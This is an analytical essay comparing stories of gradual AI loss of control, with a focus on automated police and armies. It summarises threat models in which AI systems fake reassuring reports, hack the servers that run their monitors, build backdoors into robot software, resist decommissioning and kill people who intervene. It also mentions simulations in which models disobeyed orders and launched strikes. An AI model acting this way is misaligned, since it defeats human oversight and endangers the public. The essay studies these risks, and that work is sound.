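# Who ends up holding police and military force in stories of gradual AI loss of control

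## Why rulers have needed people to use force, and what automation changes

In the scenario of gradual loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI), people lose the ability to steer society by delegating to AI systems in many small steps, in companies, public offices and homes, without a sudden seizure of power to start the process. Several writers who expect this have told it as a story. Some of their stories end with leaders giving an order to an automated police force or army that does not carry it out, while others have no such scene. The difference bears on where people would lose control, and so on where they should guard it. It also relates to an old subject in political thought, the dependence of rulers on the people who use force for them.

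Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. In a modern state, police, security services and armies hold most of it. The phrase goes back at least to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As the economists Li, Roland and Xie recount, Hobbes held that only a sovereign with "coercive power" could keep people in awe and so prevent a war of every man against every man. But no sovereign can overawe a country without other people to carry the weapons.

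In a sudden takeover, one AI system becomes capable enough to overpower human institutions and does so in a single move, perhaps after deceiving people for a while. Gradual loss of control can happen without an attack. People hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and eventually they can no longer take the tasks back.

Standard definitions of AI loss of control now cover both sudden and gradual cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and allows for scenarios that unfold at very different speeds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. One route it lists is a slow change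 in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for that route in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the scenario its usual name. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because none could run without them, and that the pressure to serve them fades as machines take over the work. Armed force has a modest place in the argument, as one of three contributions by citizens to the state that they examine, alongside taxes and the working of the law.

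### How soldiers and police restrain a ruler

In the eighteenth century David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". Hume argued that governments rest on opinion, because they last only while enough people believe in obeying them. Even a despot such as the sultan of Egypt, who might drive unarmed subjects like animals, had to lead the mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept the sultan in power, "like men, by their opinion". A Roman emperor had to lead the praetorian guard the same way.

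Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence ties a government to human values. One is through the ties that soldiers and police have to the population. They have parents, neighbours and a home region, and a government that does too much harm to the groups they come from risks turning its own forces against it. They might rebel, or they might stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler who knows this has a reason to hold back before anyone has disobeyed.

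The protection covers only the groups that supply the forces. A ruler who recruits from one region or sect can use force more freely against everybody else, and one who recruits abroad, as the sultans did with the mamluks, can use it more freely against nearly everybody at home.

The other channel is the refusal check, the limit on rulers that comes from soldiers, police and officials being able to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that refusal can come from a whole organisation, as when a general staff will not deploy its troops, or from one soldier with a rifle. The refusal check can work even where the population channel fails, because a soldier with no ties to a crowd may still be unwilling to shoot into it.

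Shame and law, as well as conscience, can lead people to refuse orders to use force. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points to shame, with the example of the South Korean soldiers who entered the National Assembly under martial law in 2024 and did not fire on the unarmed people resisting them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, discuss Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical, from a US Supreme Court dissent, of a president who orders a Navy commando unit to assassinate a political rival. The commandos have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president is immune from prosecution, and they know that a court may try them if they obey.

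Civilians are part of this check too. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people trying to grab power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus.

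These two channels are not necessarily strong. Human forces have carried out a great many terrible orders, including genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that dependence on people has put some limit on what governments do and has tended to bring down those that fail to support basic human needs. How much it has limited governments is a historical question, but even a weak limit can matter a good deal if there is no other.

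### What automation takes away

Machines are not drawn from any part of the population, so no group's suffering would turn a force made of them against the government. The population's suffering could then affect the force's loyalty only through the people it still needs, and Tokson expects that number to be small. A largely automated police force needs far fewer people than a traditional one, so a commander who wants a monopoly of force has fewer officers to win over. At the extreme, one person in command of the system could dominate an area without any human supporters.

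Oil states are a partial comparison. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on rentier states, which get their revenue from natural resources instead of taxes and so can be less attentive to their citizens. These states still spend some of that revenue on keeping their elites and soldiers loyal. A ruler with an automated force could spend less on soldiers.

Automation also weakens popular resistance. Police and soldiers who stand aside endanger a government only if someone is ready to overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let states predict unrest and shut it down before it creates real pressure. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance tools.

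Still, automation does not remove this channel altogether, because the people who build the machines, repair them and update their software also have leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists people at the companies building an automated military among those who might use it for a coup. Some of a ruler's dependence on soldiers therefore becomes dependence on suppliers. But a few hundred engineers are a much smaller group than an army of conscripts, and they have no particular tie to the people the weapons are aimed at.

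Automation removes the refusal check more directly. Tokson writes that automated systems will not hesitate to follow orders, and shame will not stop them from using deadly force. They also will not leak documents to a newspaper afterwards. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan use "AI henchmen" for AI agents that developers train to be loyal to whoever directs them, with no built-in constraint to follow the law. No court can meaningfully punish such an agent, so it lacks the fear of punishment that might stop a human commando.

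How much automation weakens the check provided by officers' ability to refuse depends on which step the machine takes over. Some of the police robots that Tokson describes in China patrol public places, recognise the faces of wanted people and follow them until officers arrive. An officer still has to make the arrest and can decide against it. Other robots knock suspects over or fire a net to immobilise them, which shifts the human decision to whoever configured or directed the robot.

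Developers could try to build machines that refuse some orders. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the US Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents refuse illegal orders and the government proves this with a specified evaluation before deploying them. Such machines seem much better than ones that obey every order. They would not restore the old check, however, because soldiers with different upbringings each decide for themselves, while all copies of a model share the disposition that one training process gave them. Whoever controls the training can change that disposition, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, a secret phrase that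 switches the constraint off.

Armed forces may not want such machines anyway. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not follow procedure. They ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons could permit such disobedience. They doubt that anyone should build these systems if disobedience is too risky to allow.

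Yet the incentives to build them are strong even if nobody is plotting to escape restraint. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to conclude that AI systems are faster and potentially cheaper than human operators, and that failing to adopt them looks irresponsible while rivals press ahead. Democracies have these incentives too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among the tools autocracies could use against their own citizens, but still wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way that does not make them resemble those autocracies.

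Kulveit and colleagues add a domestic motive for automating force. AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to any government that values stability over other things. But successful control is a big condition. A ruler can bargain with a hesitant general, raise the troops' pay or court-martial the ringleaders, and none of this works on software. AI systems are useful to a ruler because they don't fear punishment, but this also means the ruler can't threaten them if they stop responding. A government that replaces soldiers with machines avoids one kind of disobedience but has to rely entirely on engineering to prevent the others.

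### Three ways to lose an automated force

"Losing" an automated army or police force can mean that it breaks down, obeys someone else, or acts for itself. Stories about AI do not always make clear which of these has happened.

A force breaks down when it stops working as its operators intended and no one else directs it. Fujimoto and Benz list some ordinary causes: AI models produce confident falsehoods, they perform worse in conditions unlike those of their training, and when several work together, one failure can set off others. The army may then sit idle or fire at the wrong target. Either way, nobody gains the coercive power that the government has lost. The consequences can still be very bad, because another country may mistake an accident for an attack, and a government that cannot explain why its weapons fired will struggle to convince others that they will not fire again.

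An automated force can work as designed and still take commands from the wrong person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions political subversion, backdoors, instructions that insiders insert, and cyberattack as ways this could happen. Humans would still hold coercive power, but the person in control might be an agent of a foreign state, a supplier's employee or an official who wants to stay in government. Cyberattack has an advantage over bombing because it can give the attacker an automated army in working order instead of destroying it.

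A force acts for itself when its AI systems plan and act towards aims that their commanders' orders no longer determine. The systems need not be conscious or resentful to do this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes this possibility from the more familiar worry that AI enforcement will give enormous legal power to the people who control the AI agents. If people lose that control, the agents may direct their enforcement powers themselves, in new and unpredictable ways.

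There is a little experimental evidence that AI models do not always obey orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues, published in 2025, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The simulations were text-based and used models from 2024 and early 2025. They make it easy to believe that a single model might disobey, but they are very weak evidence about whether an entire army would.

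From a command post, it may be hard at first to tell whether an automated force is acting for itself, has been stolen by a rival or has broken down. In each case, an order goes out and nothing happens. A machine that has correctly refused an illegal order would look the same. Only a force that acts for itself clearly fits the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A stolen army is still under somebody's control, so its theft is a coup or a conquest. If an army has broken down, nobody controls it, but this counts as loss of control only if getting it working again is extremely costly or impossible. That depends largely on what else has happened by then, particularly on whether people can still repair or replace the machines without help from other machines.

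*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a survey of how researchers describe these scenarios, contrasts a quick, open takeover with an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point at which people lose control. If a slow, mostly civilian story ends with armed systems that do not obey, their disobedience could be just such a trigger, and the long build-up would then explain far more than the military does. But control of the military could also have been decisive throughout. A government would fall back on force to shut down data centres, seize companies or enforce a law that the machines' owners resist, so as long as its orders to use force still work, it can perhaps take back anything it has delegated.

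## Stories in which armed systems stop obeying

The best-known ending of this kind takes up a few sentences near the close of *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Christiano wanted to replace the usual picture of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover by one malicious system. He expected a slower, more widespread failure, with AI systems already at work throughout the economy and the state before anything went badly wrong.

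### A cascade of failures and an ignored order

Early in the post, machine learning makes institutions, including police forces, much better at whatever they can measure. People want less crime, but police can more easily measure complaints and how safe citizens say they feel, so automated law enforcement works to improve those figures. This may do some good for a while. Eventually the system keeps the figures good by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. At this stage no one has lost control of an armed force, at least on paper, and the system still delivers the numbers it was built to deliver.

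The armed endings come instead from what Christiano calls influence-seeking. An influence-seeking AI system behaves well only as long as doing so gains it influence. Developers could create one unintentionally, because training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because pleasing the people in charge of training is a good way to get influence.

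Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Systems that seek influence could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, and the system might settle on roughly the intended goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretence. If systems do come to seek influence, testing for good behaviour may only teach them to look good. Once they can outthink human inspectors, people also have to automate the inspection, using systems trained in a similar way.

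Occasionally a system misbehaves openly. An automated corporation runs off with its money, or a law enforcement system abruptly starts seizing resources and defends itself when people detect its bad behaviour and try to decommission it. Christiano sees no clear line between this and the police system that games its complaint figures. A system that resists decommission might be pursuing a badly chosen measure, or it might never have cared about the measure. These incidents happen while people can still recover from them, so they could serve as warnings. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without a clear warning governments may not pay for expensive precautions.

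In Christiano's story, society eventually depends so heavily on machines that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, his term for many automated systems failing in the same period. Influence-seeking systems do best by cooperating with existing institutions until that point, but afterward they may do better by causing a collapse and controlling what is left.

The first of the post's two armed endings is a cascade that begins at a time of unusual weakness, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained in, so they start to fail too, and frightened people add failures of their own. The result is probably a great deal of obvious destruction, with no chance to correct course afterwards. Unlike in an ordinary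 disaster, powerful influence-seeking systems survive, and people probably can't get rid of them.

War is one of several things that could set off the cascade of failures Christiano describes. He adds that the outcome might be hard to distinguish from a conflict, since many people may sympathise with the AI systems. But no army appears in the story, and no automated force refuses an order. The failing systems could just as well run power grids or payments. Some have stopped cooperating and others have broken down.

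Christiano then describes how humanity could reach a similar fate without an overt catastrophe, if it lasts long enough. As police forces, government offices and militaries become more automated, human control over them depends on an increasingly complicated system. One day leaders may find that they have authority in name only. For example, they might give an order that automated forces do not carry out. This may cause panic and a strong response, but the response can run into the same problem, and by then it may be too late to regain control.

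Christiano's ending depends almost entirely on the response failing too. A government can deal with one unit that ignores an order if it has other units, police and technicians. In this ending, the government turns to them and they fail as well. The post does not say what the strong response would be, so it also leaves open which institutions would have to fail for that response to fail.

These two endings are distinct, though they are easily merged into one story in which war breaks out and the robots refuse to fight. The cascade requires a shock and is very destructive, and everybody notices it. The ignored order requires only time, and leaders discover the problem when they try to use an authority they may have lost long before. It may involve no violence at all. Christiano counts it among "bloodless revolutions", which influence-seeking systems could also carry out legally or by deception.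 Even there, the army is only an example, though commenters on the post disagreed about how much weight to give it.

### Forces that learn to look successful

Christiano returned to the subject in 2021 with a longer story that has no influence-seeking systems. Its AI systems pursue roughly what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to people, including people who investigate later. He also writes much more about the army than he did in the earlier story.

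At the start, human commanders control the weapons. AI systems already design drones for defence contractors and help the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in battle, because the fighting would be too fast and complicated for people to follow. The commanders can't judge a swarm's tactics by reading its plans, so in peacetime they judge them by results in war games.

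In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they could corrupt the communications coming out of it and make everything there look fine. This is the clearest military warning in any of these stories. The drones acted this way because their training rewarded reports of a safe city, and faking those reports was easier than defending the city, not because they had rebelled.

The military easily fixes the problem by checking satellites and other indicators instead of relying on communications from the city. Companies make similar fixes after a factory colludes with its auditors to report output that brought in no revenue. When people discover a fraud, they apply a large penalty in training, so AI systems learn to avoid anything that somebody might later recognise as fraud. These fixes work, but as the world gets more complicated, eventually only machines understand them. The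 automated army ends up "incomprehensible even to the humans in charge of it", with AI systems handling procurement and fully automated contractors building the weapons.

People could still shut the whole thing down at this point, but no country wants to do it alone. A country that did would be accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen if it stopped and China did not.

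Control of force inside the country passes to automated systems for defensive reasons. Once drones can do harm that nobody can trace to a legal person, every city needs automated defences, and drones would steal, kidnap and extort in cities without good ones. Christiano expects the fear of this to prompt action before it gets so bad. Governments solve the problem with regulations and surveillance that make attacks easier to trace. Automated regulators and automated police run the new system, and people trust them because nobody seems to be getting hurt.

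Later still, people can tell whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. The systems meant to stop anyone from building up a paramilitary force have only one real goal, which is that no problem ever gets reported. Watchdog systems also exist, but they can always produce a frightening story, and people have grown numb to them.

Then the systems for detecting problems break down, and no report shows it. Machines put security flaws into sensors or physically destroy them, disrupt communications, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. Humans who would try to intervene are "stopped or killed". Christiano does not say which machines do this. They could be the army, the city defences, or something from a factory nobody understood. No war or disaster sets off the breakdown. The machines do not ignore an order either, because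 the commanders see nothing that would make them give one.

One reader asked why a security system would not earn a reward by blowing the whistle. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain risks to them, so the ending requires plans whose danger people cannot see even when another AI points it out. Christiano called this requirement one of the big ways in which the story was more pessimistic than expected, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of several counts, including how hard alignment turns out to be and how competently society handles AI. The ending is more troubling because the people in the story are competent enough to fix every problem they can detect.

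Two years later, Christiano (2023) described the same kind of world in more general terms in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, and called it the single most likely scenario leading to catastrophe. In this world, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, enforce the law and would fight any war. They would do the fighting because decisions have to be quick, and because each side may deliberately make the conflict complicated for the other.

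Christiano also explained in the talk why correcting bad behaviour might not help. Suppose an AI system breaks a server and people give it a low reward. Training could teach it to stop misbehaving, or to make sure that no human ever goes back and marks its behaviour as bad. Christiano did not know which lesson a system would learn. Armed systems that had learned the second could use their weapons to stop people from marking their behaviour as bad.

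Still, Christiano did not think handing force to AI was in itself the mistake. Even in the talk's optimistic futures, AI systems could eventually take over if they acted together, and people are safe because the systems would not try. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the systems that police and monitor would fail at the same time as everything else. Christiano thought people would probably have been all right if every system trained with deep learning had turned against them in 2023.

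### An arms race that builds a disobedient army

The 2023 podcast *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* also includes an ignored order, with much more of the history leading up to it. Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how misaligned AI systems could overpower humanity. Shulman described several routes, and the army disobeys in the one where the AI systems are patient.

Shulman's story begins with computers. The tools people use to control an AI system are all software, including the programs that adjust it in training, the monitors that track what it does, and any lie detector researchers might invent. An AI system that can hack the servers it runs on can disable all of these and keep producing reassuring reports. Shulman thinks this is the critical thing to watch for, because people could lose control at this stage, relatively early and without knowing it.

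After that, the AI systems only have to wait while people build dangerous robot armies for them. Each great power fears that a rival with a vastly larger robot industry would leave it helpless. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back from building these armies, but as others catch up, its leaders feel they have to take the risk. AI systems run the factories, so the build-up can be very quick once a government approves it, and the resulting force is far larger than any under direct human control.

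The takeover can then be an anticlimax. Leaders give an order to a largely automated military, perhaps one only months old, and it does not obey, leaving people with no force that can oppose it.

Patel doubted that anyone would be naive enough to give one AI system access to all the robots. Shulman replied that this precaution would come too late, because AI systems would already have designed the robots' software to be vulnerable from the bottom up. Patel then cited a human precedent. Ken Thompson, a developer of the Unix operating system, revealed when he received the Turing Award that a secret login could be hidden in the system. Shulman also thought a formal army wasn't necessary, because whoever controls a huge robot industry can use it as an army.

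This explains why the strong response fails, which Christiano's version leaves unexplained. Every system the leaders could turn to has the same hidden compromise. But it also makes the story less gradual, because the AI systems secretly seize the servers near the beginning and what follows only looks like ordinary delegation. In Christiano's version, where an order is ignored, people may lose control without any such seizure.

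Shulman also argues that guerrilla resistance would not stop the takeover. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten a technologically superior army. Shulman answered that the superior army in those wars could destroy any fixed position but, under its legal and ethical constraints, could not suppress person-to-person violence. AI would be good at that, because billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and there would be enough machine labour to go through everything they record. In this story, people would have to prevent the takeover well before there is a robot army.

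The AI systems might not wait until they control an army, because a system that expects developers to replace it, or people to discover it, has a reason to act early. Shulman's other routes use things a system could get without an army, such as stolen money, bioweapons and bargains with governments that have fallen behind.

Until AI plotters have subverted the controls, training pushes them to deliver whatever people rate highly, which could include evidence of their own conspiracy and good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. This makes their task difficult, and human coup plotters have not had to work under the same pressure. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate covers all violent routes combined, not a robot army specifically.

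### A handover that the generals approve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), written with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises, tells a much faster story. It is closer to a takeover than to gradual loss of control, but it describes in unusual detail how weapons pass from people to machines. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it. In the darker of two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model anyway, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

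Agent-5 has no army at first. It could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, so it works through ordinary politics instead. Even so, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. This rough point of no return comes before the robot build-up begins, and people may not notice it.

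In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. One selling point, according to a footnote, is that Agent-5 has been the country's best strategist in every war game. By the end of the year, special economic zones with little red tape and AI as central planner are producing a million robots a month.

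In September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo described to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez how a company with superintelligent AI would produce robots. It would buy or partner with car factories and convert them, because robots and cars need similar components. At first it would also hire untrained people and coach them through the work on their phones.

By 2029 America and China are heavily armed, including with insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before being noticed. The two sides' AI systems negotiate a peace. Under international monitoring, America replaces Agent-5 on all its chips with a jointly designed model, Consensus-1, and China does the same with its own AI. The treaty is a real compromise between the two AI systems, but both are misaligned. Because they were already deep inside both militaries, replacing them gives a single successor control of both sides' weapons. This happens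 with both governments' approval, without anyone stealing the robots or the robots ignoring a general's order.

The killing starts in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to the robot economy's expansion. Biological weapons kill nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

A government loses control of its armed forces in the other ending of *AI 2027*, the one meant to be hopeful. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a trustworthy AI, Safer-4, while China trusts DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, and integrates it into the military. DeepCent-2 offers to betray the Chinese government in return for resources in space. Safer-4 makes the deal and reports all of it to the White House. When pro-democracy protests spread in China in about 2030, AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless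 coup aided by drones leads to elections.

The Chinese leaders have lost control of their machines in much the way Christiano imagined. But the American government knew about the bargain and comes out of it far more powerful.

### The stories compared

These stories show what their writers find plausible, not what anyone has observed, so several stories with a similar ending are not several pieces of evidence for it. The writers also draw on one another: Shulman discussed the 2019 post with Christiano in its comments, Christiano credits a wider community with shaping the 2021 story, and the 2028 chapter of *AI 2027* links to Patel's interview with Shulman. Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The dates are even less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single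 most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with somewhat later medians, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2029 by the time of the interview with Rodriguez.

The stories help show what an author has to assume to reach a given ending. If an army disobeys, the author has to explain why every possible response also fails. If the generals never notice anything wrong, as in Christiano's 2021 story, the author has to explain why no warning reaches them.

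| Story | How force passes to machines | What brings on the end | Ignored order? | Violence | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*: the cascade | Automation spreads through society; no army appears | A war, disaster or cyberattack sets off failures that spread | No | Probably widespread destruction | Nothing afterwards; beforehand, depend less on brittle machines |
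| *What failure looks like*: the quiet ending | Police, bureaucracies and militaries automate bit by bit | Leaders try to use their authority | Yes, and the response may fail too | Possibly none | Perhaps nothing |
| Christiano's 2021 story | AI systems design, buy and run the weapons; cities need automated defences | The systems that detect problems fail without a trace | No, since commanders see no reason to give one | Machines stop or kill those who would intervene | Shut the system down early, at a military cost; nothing at the end |
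| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | AI systems subvert their controls, then an arms race builds a robot army | The AI systems have enough hardware to stop pretending | Yes | Not needed if the army simply disobeys | Protect the software controls early; revolt is hopeless later |
| *AI 2027*: the race ending | Generals take humans out of the loop; a treaty installs one AI on both sides | People get in the way of the robot economy | No | Bioweapons kill almost everyone and drones kill the rest | Almost nothing after December 2027 |
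| *AI 2027*: the slowdown ending | Both militaries adopt robots and AI advice | Protests in China | In effect, when AI systems sabotage the suppression | The coup is bloodless | Chinese leaders lose power; the US government gains it |

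## Stories in which people lose control without an armed revolt

Other writers reach much the same end without any machine disobeying an order. The army may work perfectly well, but people lose control anyway because using force would not help or would bring losses they are unwilling to accept. Each story still reaches a point where somebody would have to use force to regain control, and the writer has to explain why that doesn't happen or doesn't work.

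### Companies that nobody can afford to shut down

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of a story called the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another and use robotic factories, until they need nothing from companies outside the group. Most of their human workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

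No one in this story intends harm. Each company roughly tries to maximise production, but its real objectives are opaque parameters tuned on whatever made money in the early years. Consumers get many cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The courts are little help because antitrust policy looks at whether consumers are worse off, and they appear to be doing very well.

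By the time everyone can see that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere and "well-defended", and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people die out.

This first version does not say whether anyone tried force. Critch's variant 1c is more explicit, and its governments are more competent. Banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose importance. When some people ask officials to shut the companies down, the officials find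 no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they leave the companies running.

A government in this position may still have an army that obeys, but it has no target it can destroy without starving its own population. If the soldiers are human, they might also refuse to fire on fellow citizens who are defending their food supply, and that refusal would protect the companies.

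It is less clear who defends the factories. "Well-defended" could mean good locks and cybersecurity, or armed drones. If it means drones, the companies have a private army, and the state must have already lost its monopoly of force, which the story doesn't describe. The prospect of civil war suggests armed drones or something similar, though human dependants could perhaps do the fighting.

In Critch's fastest version, 1d, a fictional company releases software for running decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make and carry out business deals by themselves. Within six months these organisations are having mines and fortified facilities built. One of them buys real estate companies and builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners also receive free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Most people get their news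 from articles that the organisations have selected to make themselves look good.

Early in the second year, a news site reports that one of the organisations has persuaded every nuclear power to give up its nuclear weapons. The public celebrates. The story mentions in passing that lethal drones visited some of the leaders to pressure them to agree.

The drones are an armed threat against heads of state, and the threat comes before self-copying factories start to cover the planet. It also removes the weapons governments could most plausibly have used to destroy those factories later. So half a sentence in a story that seems to be about trade and free housing describes something very like a coup. Without the drones, the author would need another reason for every nuclear power to disarm, and the false good news might not be enough.

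Version 1d also explains the fortifications. Three organisations that build the self-copying factories divide up the Earth to avoid a conflict, and each fortifies its sector against the other two. These defences then keep people out as well. A similar explanation could work in the slower versions. Companies guard their sites against thieves, saboteurs and rivals, and governments allow it because the companies have good reasons, so the guards are already there when a government wants to come in.

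Critch focuses less on these details than on what all the versions share, a "robust agent-agnostic process" that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competitive pressure to produce works similarly in the Production Web, where the ending is the same whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first. If this is right, a government that sent troops into one company's factories would achieve little, because competitors would take over that company's business. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure and building AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalise people.

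A reviewer of the post was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most of this, but the assumption matters for the use of force. If farms and waterworks automate late, or keep the staff and equipment to run without the companies, a government can shut the companies down without starving anyone, so it loses its main reason not to fight them.

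### A state that no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose police and army still function. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and AI systems do much of the work of carrying out the laws. People remain formally sovereign, but as the state needs its citizens less, it may come to treat human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk.

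*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of the paper, describes a scenario that requires only that machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making and companionship. It contrasts this with the usual scenarios, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people or betray them in a coordinated way. A ministry can replace a clerk with software for ordinary reasons, and an army can replace a driver for the same kind of reasons. No AI system has to seek control of the army, because the army keeps serving the state as the state changes.

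Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may be richer and safer than before. Citizens might have excellent hospitals and very little crime but no real say in what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even what they need. The state might stop protecting them, give their land and electricity to other uses, or suppress them when they object.

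The order of these losses makes resistance difficult. People can still resist while they are losing only relative influence, but they have little reason to because their lives are improving. If absolute disempowerment follows and gives them every reason to resist, they may no longer be able to. A general strike does not hurt a state in which machines do the work, and a crowd in the capital faces police who will not change sides.

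So this scenario can happen without any machine disobeying, but at least in its worst form, where people starve, it depends on obedient machines. Hungry people would try to get into a working power station or a full warehouse, and somebody has to keep them out. This coercion is easy to overlook because nobody seizes anything and it consists of ordinary enforcement of laws that no longer serve the people living under them.

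### Armies that no country can disarm

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways to lose control of AI. In one of them, a short scenario called "erosion of control", nobody can give up the military itself. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper proposes that states deter rivals' dangerous AI projects, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

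The scenario begins in business, where managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind those who do. Once AI systems set the pace, companies need still more AI to keep up. The systems start with emails and administrative chores and end up running whole departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the systems off is then possible in principle but ruinous, as it would be with the power grid.

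Armed forces come to depend on AI in the same way. A country that took AI out of its military would endanger its security, so governments have to rely on automated defence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI has power here because an army without it would lose to an army with it, and that this power "does not stem from any outright seizure".

In this story, the decisive order would be to disarm, or at least to go back to older weapons. The machines might well comply, but leaders never give the order because they expect a rival to take advantage. People in Christiano's 2021 story face the same problem at the stage when they could still shut everything down.

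An agreement to disarm together would remove the difficulty, but Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in such agreements. In discussing a voluntary halt to AI development, they argue that militaries want the same hazardous capabilities a halt would forbid, and that a treaty without means of verification would be ineffective. They also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command and control. This advice makes sense if rivals are doing the same, but it is also how the dependence in their own scenario develops. They say technical fixes alone cannot keep such command systems under meaningful human control.

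Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. This could work against a large project that spies can find. It would be much less useful against a slow erosion of control, which happens in thousands of offices and depots, including in the rival countries. A government would have to attack a great many sites, many of them its own.

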